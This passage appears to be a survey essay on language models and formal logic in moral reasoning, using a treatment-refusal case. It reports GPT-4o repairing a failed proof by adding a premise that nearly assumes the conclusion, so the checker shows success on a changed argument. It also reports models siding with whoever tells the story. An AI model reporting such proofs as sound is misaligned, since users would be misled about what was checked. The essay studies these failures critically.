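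A further test covered all 2,186 possible starting positions in each of 30 networks. In a typical network, about 870 of these positions led to a full equilibrium, but there were only about 22 different equilibria among them, so reflection eliminates most positions. In every network, however, each of the seven sentences was accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another, so a different starting position could reverse the verdict on any sentence.

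*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses a different model and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Its simulated people consider cases one at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments. A case is a list of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the largest share of features in which another case can differ from the central one and still be covered. For some cases, people have an intuition about whether the principle should apply. When the principle and the intuition conflict, a person can ignore the intuition, change the central case, change the tolerance or postpone the decision.

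Suppose two doctors are working out which refusals are binding, using four features: whether the patient is competent, is informed, has repeated the refusal, and has put it in writing. Both start with the same central case, YYYN, a competent and informed patient who has repeated the refusal but not written it down, and both allow a difference of one feature from it. They then consider NYYY, an informed patient who is no longer competent but has refused repeatedly and in writing. Both feel that this refusal is binding, but it differs from the central case in two features.

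Each doctor changes the central case as little as possible, one to NYYN and the other to YYYY. Both new principles cover the troublesome patient, but the doctors now disagree about other patients. If a competent, informed patient has refused once in writing (YYNY), the second doctor considers the refusal binding and the first does not. The doctors started with the same principle, case and intuition, and neither made a mistake.

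With five features there are 128 non-trivial principles of this kind, so two people who chose at random would rarely agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran groups of ten and counted how many equilibria each group reached. They varied how much the members had in common, including their starting principles, their intuitions, the order in which they met the cases and their habits for handling conflicts. The whole group reached a single equilibrium only under very restricted conditions, most of them implausible in real life. Agreement became more likely, but was not guaranteed, when everyone's intuitions clustered around a shared necessary condition, such as competence.

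Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that real people would find agreement even harder, because their model is designed to favour success. For example, every simulated person always reaches an equilibrium and never misapplies a principle. But some of these simplifications may work against agreement between people. Simulated people can never reconsider a case they have accepted or rejected, so an early choice like the two doctors' limits everything that comes later. In Beisbart and colleagues' model, people can reverse earlier verdicts, which may be one reason its results look better, although the two models differ in so many ways that a direct comparison is risky.

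In both sets of simulations, people reflect alone. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that when real communities agree, it is partly because their members have contact with each other. The physician and the sister can talk, and one of them may change their mind. Neither model can show whether that would happen because of a better argument or because one of them got tired of arguing.

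## Language models as translators and arguers

The physician and the sister argue in English, but a prover or solver takes formulas as input. Writing formulas requires training in logic, which few doctors have. A language model can write them in seconds. It can also argue about the patient directly, without formulas, and many people already ask language models for moral advice. It makes mistakes in both roles, and a prover or solver can catch only some of them.

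### From prose to a checked proof

Farjami and colleagues divide the work between a language model and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The model starts with some premises, a conclusion and an explanation of why the conclusion follows, all in English. The work then has four stages:

1. **Translation.** The model analyses the grammar of each sentence, writes the sentence as a formula and sketches a proof.
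2. **Checking.** The system tests whether Isabelle can read the formulas and whether the premises contradict each other.
3. **Proof.** Isabelle's automated tools try to derive the conclusion.
4. **Repair.** If a step of the proof fails, the system returns that step to the model, which rewrites the explanation. The cycle then starts again, for up to three rounds of repair.

In KD, the standard deontic logic, the model translates "You must stop the car" as Op, where p stands for "you stop the car". The model is instructed to reuse a letter whenever two sentences mention the same action, which should prevent a conflict from being missed because the same treatment has two letters. It is also instructed to write explanatory links as "if … then". This is riskier in ethics, because a patient's refusal can be a reason not to treat even when the doctor should treat anyway.

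The 47 cases from medical ethics include 19 conflicts between reasons and 13 scenarios about euthanasia. Only three are classified specifically as undercuts, like the case of the feverish patient. The other 56 cases test ordinary logic, common sense, default assumptions, and the relations between words like "must" and "may".

Farjami and colleagues ran all 103 cases with two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1, in four logics. The table gives the percentage of cases that ended in a valid proof and the percentage of syntax errors:

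| Logic | Proved, GPT-4o | Proved, DeepSeek | Syntax errors, GPT-4o | Syntax errors, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 39.8 | 42.7 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| KD | 77.7 | 76.7 | 1.9 | 7.8 |
| System E | 51.5 | 60.2 | 12.6 | 16.5 |
| Carmo and Jones | 74.8 | 61.2 | 5.8 | 19.4 |

(The paper prints DeepSeek's success rate with system E as 6019.0, presumably a slip for 60.19, which would be 62 cases.)

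The best combination, GPT-4o with KD, succeeded in 80 of the 103 cases (77.67%). Farjami and colleagues describe a trade-off in which first-order logic causes fewer syntax errors but yields fewer proofs. This holds for DeepSeek, but with GPT-4o, KD caused fewer syntax errors and yielded more proofs than first-order logic. The two dyadic logics, which have a special operator for conditional duties, caused the most syntax errors with both models.

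KD has an advantage with moral arguments because "obligatory" implies "permitted" by its axiom D, while first-order logic needs that as a separate premise. First-order logic still did best on the common-sense cases, where duties matter less. Some of the differences in results may also come from the instructions, which the researchers wrote separately for each logic. Translations into first-order logic had to describe events and the people taking part in them, whereas a translation into KD could use a single letter for a whole clause. Leaving out that detail makes a proof less likely to fail, but it also means that less of the original argument gets checked.

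### What the repairs add

For the feverish patient, only Carmo and Jones's logic led to a valid proof. The explanation treats the refusal and the benefit as opposing reasons, but none of the four logics has a symbol for "is a reason for". In KD, GPT-4o represented each claim about a reason by a single letter with no logical connection to the duty to treat. In system E, it first used conditional duties but replaced them with single letters during the repairs.

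With Carmo and Jones's logic, GPT-4o kept both reasons as conditional duties. It then added a sentence to the explanation: the obligation to provide the life-saving treatment "takes precedence" when a refusal is not autonomous. It encoded this as another conditional duty, that the doctor ought to treat given a non-autonomous refusal. Isabelle could then derive the conclusion.

The repaired argument is valid, but it differs from the one Farjami and colleagues started with. In the original explanation, the delirious patient's refusal does not count at all. The repair turns this undercut into a ranking, in which the refusal still counts but the duty to treat takes precedence. The two versions could give different answers if the nurse offered the patient a vitamin pill of very little value, because the refusal could outweigh the pill's benefit only if it still counted. A doctor who read only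 "proof found" would not know that the argument had changed.

The added sentence also comes very close to assuming the conclusion. Anyone who accepts that a doctor ought to treat whenever a refusal is not autonomous, and that this refusal is not autonomous, hardly needs the general principles of autonomy and wellbeing. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's formalisation method includes a check for unnecessary premises, which might expose repairs like this one.

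A more serious problem is that the same procedure could probably support the opposite conclusion. To prove "You ought not to give this treatment", the model could add the premise that respect for a refusal takes precedence even when the patient is confused. This is a bad moral principle, but it's consistent with the facts, so the check for contradictions would not stop it. Farjami and colleagues say that they make no claim about how anyone should judge the cases, and that they have not tested whether people would find the repairs natural. The success rate of 77.67% therefore measures how often the model could complete a proof, and some of those proofs may rest on premises that nobody in the hospital would accept. Running each case again with the opposite conclusion would be an easy way to test how meaningful the successes are.

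### Mistakes about "must" and "may"

A translator also needs to understand what words like "must" and "may" imply. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tests this without a prover. It gives a language model one or two premises and a possible conclusion, and asks whether the conclusion follows.

One part of the test has 640 problems about obligation and permission, which follow eleven patterns. For example, "You are not permitted to litter" implies "It is mandatory not to litter". Another part has 480 problems with two premises, one of them a rule. Ozeki and colleagues built matching problems about certainty and possibility to see whether any difficulty was specific to norms. They also varied the content, so that some sentences agree with common sense, some contradict it ("It is not obligatory to care for your children"), and some use invented verbs.

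Ozeki and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o gave the expected answer on 84% of the 640 problems when given no examples. Asking it to reason step by step made almost no difference (85%), but showing it one worked example of each pattern raised the score to 97%. The researchers caution that this improvement may come from matching surface patterns.

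Without examples, GPT-4o accepted the step from "obligatory" to "permitted" (axiom D) in only 57% of the problems. Oddly, it always accepted the step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory", which is logically equivalent.

Some of the apparent inconsistency comes from the test. One of its five phrases for permission is "You can choose to", so one problem asks whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". GPT-4o answered that it does not, because "can choose to" suggests that the action is optional, which is a sensible reading of the English. An optional action is Pp ∧ P¬p, which is inconsistent with Op in standard deontic logic. The model's answer was arguably wrong only because the researchers intended the phrase to mean Pp. A translator has to choose between the same two formulas when a patient's relative says "she can choose to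 have the operation".

Another of GPT-4o's low scores has a similar explanation. The model often accepted steps like the one from "You must pay your taxes" to "You must pay your taxes or evade them". The researchers counted this as an error because it sounds wrong to most people. But the step is valid in standard deontic logic, by the same inheritance principle that led from the doctor's duty to treat to a duty to treat or sing. Someone who works in KD would therefore want a model to accept such steps.

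All the models also had trouble with rules that involve "not", and these mistakes are harder to excuse. If a doctor must treat a patient who is unconscious, it doesn't follow that the doctor has no duty to treat one who is awake, since there may be other reasons to treat. The models often accepted invalid inferences like this.

Content also affected the answers, although it doesn't affect whether an inference is valid. On the 640 problems, with no examples, GPT-4o scored 94% when the sentences agreed with common sense and 72% when they contradicted it. Phi-4 showed the opposite pattern. If a translator has GPT-4o's weakness, it will handle familiar moral positions better than unpopular ones. In a dispute, it might then produce sound formulas for the physician and faulty ones for the sister, or the other way round, and the prover's results would make the translation error look like a flaw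 in that person's argument.

### Counting contradictions in a model's answers

If language models reason unreliably about duties, their own moral positions may be inconsistent. The three small models that Nokhiz and colleagues tested for this were GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The researchers used four scenarios:

- A woman with late-stage dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the shop.
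- A library manager has to choose between busy branches and small ones.
- A hospital director funds care for ten dying children instead of a screening clinic that would save fifty adults a year.
- A manager has to decide whether to dismiss an employee who has broken the rules repeatedly but is sorry.

For each scenario, the researchers wrote three prompts in the language of duties, three about outcomes and three about virtues, without naming any theory. They gave the resulting 36 prompts to three models, which produced 108 answers. People and Gemini-based agents translated the answers into logic, and the researchers compared the three answers in each group with one another. This gave 108 comparisons, 36 for each school of ethics.

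| Prompts | Conflicting pairs, from the individual results | Average as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological (duties) | 9 of 36 (25%) | 25% |
| Utilitarian (outcomes) | 7 of 36 (19%) | 22% |
| Virtue ethics | 3 of 36 (8%) | 13.75% |

The printed averages for utilitarianism and virtue ethics don't match the individual results in the paper's tables, which give the lower figures in the middle column. The highest figure, 78%, comes from the dementia scenario with deontological prompts and represents seven of nine pairs, so one changed judgement would move it by eleven points.

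It also matters what the researchers counted as a conflict. In their worked example from the dementia scenario, Llama's answer to one prompt was that the correctness of the lie depends on motivations and consequences. Its answer to another was that correctness depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. Let M stand for "the choice is morally correct", B for "motivations and consequences are the basis of the decision", W for the weighing and E for considering the long-term effects. The two translations are:

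- M ↔ B
- M ↔ O(W ∧ E)

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if", so together the formulas imply B ↔ O(W ∧ E). Nokhiz and colleagues object that B describes something while O(W ∧ E) prescribes something. They conclude that the answers do not fully align, because the two differ in meaning, and present this as a case of inconsistency.

But ↔ requires only that both sides are true or both are false, and statements with different meanings can both be true. No contradiction follows from the eleven formulas that the researchers wrote for the two answers, and a model finder would have confirmed this. The formulas are all true in a model with a single world that is acceptable from itself. In that world, the child lies, does not tell the truth, and commits no straightforward violation of the duty to be truthful, and everything else that the formulas mention is true.

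The translation is also doubtful. The model wrote "It depends on weighing honesty against harm", which leaves the verdict open. But the formula means that the choice is correct exactly when there is a duty to weigh, which is a different and strange claim.

The conflicts reported for GPT-OSS-20B in the same scenario have a different weakness. According to one answer, a strict Kantian would forbid any lie, and according to another, Kantian ethics can permit a lie to someone who has lost the capacity to decide. Both statements describe what follows if one adopts Kant's view, and both are true of somebody who doesn't adopt it. At most, the answers contradict each other about Kant. Both conclude that the lie is defensible, so they agree on the question that matters to the family.

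The formulas cited for at least three of the seven conflicts in this scenario can therefore all be true together. The library example is more convincing. In Llama's answer to one prompt, spreading the money evenly was a duty, but in its answer to another, favouring the busy branches could be justified. Even so, the second answer attributed that view to utilitarians and went on to recommend fairness. The study did find shifts of emphasis, which might well mislead someone who asked only once. Its percentages are not rates of logical contradiction, though, and a solver should check each pair before anyone uses them that way.

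### Training a model to argue

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, did use a solver, though for a different purpose. They wanted to train a language model on moral dilemmas with no easy compromise. A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, extracted 185 candidates from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and wrote formulas for the situation and the two duties in each. The solver, Z3, confirmed that in 156 of them either duty could be fulfilled, but not both.

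The solver was useful for filtering a first batch of 130 dilemmas that a model had invented. It found 20 in which one action could fulfil both duties and 9 with faulty formulas. But it checked only the formulas. If the extractor had written the autonomy principle as R → ¬T and left out competence, the solver would have accepted the feverish patient's case as a real dilemma. The formulas also treat every duty as absolute and cannot express that one outweighs the other, so the solver could confirm that duties clashed but not help anyone resolve the clash.

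The researchers used the model they were training, a small version of Gemma-4 with 4.5 billion effective parameters, to both write and judge the arguments. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, such as Kant's or a utilitarian's, and wrote eight arguments each time. It then compared the arguments in pairs and picked the better one. It compared each pair in both orders, and if its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training made the model more likely to produce arguments like the winners. The researchers hoped that a model that argues better would also judge better.

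The researchers then tested the model on moral questions from outside the training material:

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places (ambiguous scenarios) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
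| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was much less sensitive to the order of the options and much more direct. It used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. Nothing in the table suggests its moral judgement improved, and two results suggest it got slightly worse.

The framing figures need some caution because each model graded its own answers. When the larger Gemma model graded them instead, it found the problem in 54% of the original answers rather than 5%. Its grades also showed the problem getting worse after training, by 4.3 percentage points, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. The fable test needs no such grader, but it measures something narrower than moral judgement, since recognising the lesson Aesop intended doesn't guarantee giving good advice.

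The researchers trained only one size of model and ran each version of the training once. They tried two variations, one using invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning before its answer. Both also reduced order-dependence, and the resulting models' judgments favored the storyteller more than the main version's did. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one run, although a larger model might behave differently.

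### Whether consistency makes judgement better

A model can become more consistent without judging better. Suppose that a question has two options, one of them right, and that a model's verdict changes when the options swap places. The model is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50% on that question. If training makes it consistent, it will score either 100% or 0%. Cutting the share of such questions from 14.3% to 6.6%, and changing nothing else, could therefore raise or lower accuracy by up to 3.85 percentage points, depending on how often the model settles on the right answer.

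In the ambiguous scenarios, people disagree about which option is right, so nobody can measure that direction. Researchers find consistency attractive partly because they can measure it without deciding which option is right.

A model can also score well on consistency by declining to decide, since one that answered "I can't decide" to everything would have a perfect score. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave the untrained model four well-chosen examples instead of training it. Its verdicts then changed with the order in only 2.1% of the ambiguous scenarios, a lower rate than the trained model's. But it also declared 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios impossible to resolve, up from 5, and accepted the user's framing in 29% of the advice posts.

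Still, the researchers' conclusion that consistency is not validity may be too broad, because they measured only consistency across different orders of the same options. They class siding with the storyteller as a failure of validity, but it is also a failure of consistency. In that test, the model hears about one quarrel from both sides. If it tells the physician that refusing treatment is the patient's right and tells the sister that saving a life comes first, it has contradicted itself about the same patient. To be consistent in this way too, a model would have to form a view about the patient that didn't depend on who was asking. That view could still be wrong, but this consistency would remove one important cause of bad advice.

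Nokhiz and colleagues argue that a model has to be coherent before anyone can align it with human values, because otherwise there is no stable position to align. That seems right but incomplete. People who rely on a model's advice need to know that a change of wording won't reverse it. But a model that consistently ignored patients' refusals would also be coherent, and it would be more dangerous than one that wavered. It would also be harder to catch, since most automatic tests check for wavering.

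None of these four studies tested the leading models of late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the Gemma, Llama and Mistral models are small, so their error rates are poor evidence about the best current systems. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) covers about 1.35 million requests to ten newer frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. It is designed to separate several sources of bias in yes-or-no moral answers, including the position of an option and the word "yes".

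The researchers sent their questions to Gemini 3 Flash through two different programs, one of which added its own context. The two sets of results correlated at only about 0.70, and the researchers excluded the set with the added context from the main analysis. So irrelevant context could still change the moral answers of at least one of these newer models. This does not establish how often the strongest models contradict themselves, or whether they translate moral arguments better than GPT-4o did.

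### Models as moral assistants

The tests above all score a model's answers, but a doctor may want help thinking rather than an answer. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) ask in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* what a language model would need to do to serve as an artificial moral assistant, a system that helps people deliberate about moral problems.

Philosophers have proposed several kinds of moral assistant. One kind would work out the right action and tell the user. Its designers would have to choose an ethical theory, and people disagree about which is right. The user might also lose the ability to think such problems through. Another kind would work out what the user's own principles require. Its designers would not have to choose a theory, but the assistant might just reinforce the user's existing views. If a doctor believes that no patient's refusal counts, the assistant will help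 the doctor ignore refusals. The designers could prohibit the worst principles, but they would have to take a moral position to do so.

Galatolo and colleagues prefer an assistant that lays out the relevant considerations and leaves the decision to the user. In their design, the user describes a problem, and the model lists the possible actions and their likely consequences. The model then turns abstract values such as loyalty or fairness into precepts for that situation and checks whether the consequences of each action fit those precepts. The precepts can change from case to case, an idea the researchers take from moral particularism.

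The value of autonomy might yield the precept "follow her refusal" for the clear-headed patient and "find out what she wanted before she fell ill" for the feverish one. A prover can do the checking once somebody has written the precepts and consequences as formulas, but it can't produce the precepts, because no rule of logic leads from the word "autonomy" to either of them.

To test these abilities, the researchers built a benchmark that scores a model's reasoning as well as its verdict. They argue that a model may reach the right verdict by matching patterns in its training data, and then fail on an unfamiliar case. They tested popular open models and found large differences between them. The models had persistent trouble with abductive moral reasoning, which means reaching a plausible conclusion that the premises suggest but do not guarantee.

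This weakness affects translation as well as advice. When a proof about the feverish patient fails, the model has to supply the missing premise by making a plausible guess about why refusals matter. GPT-4o added the premise that the duty to treat takes precedence, and Isabelle accepted the proof. If an assistant showed the doctor this premise in plain English before giving a verdict, the doctor could reply that the refusal had never counted.
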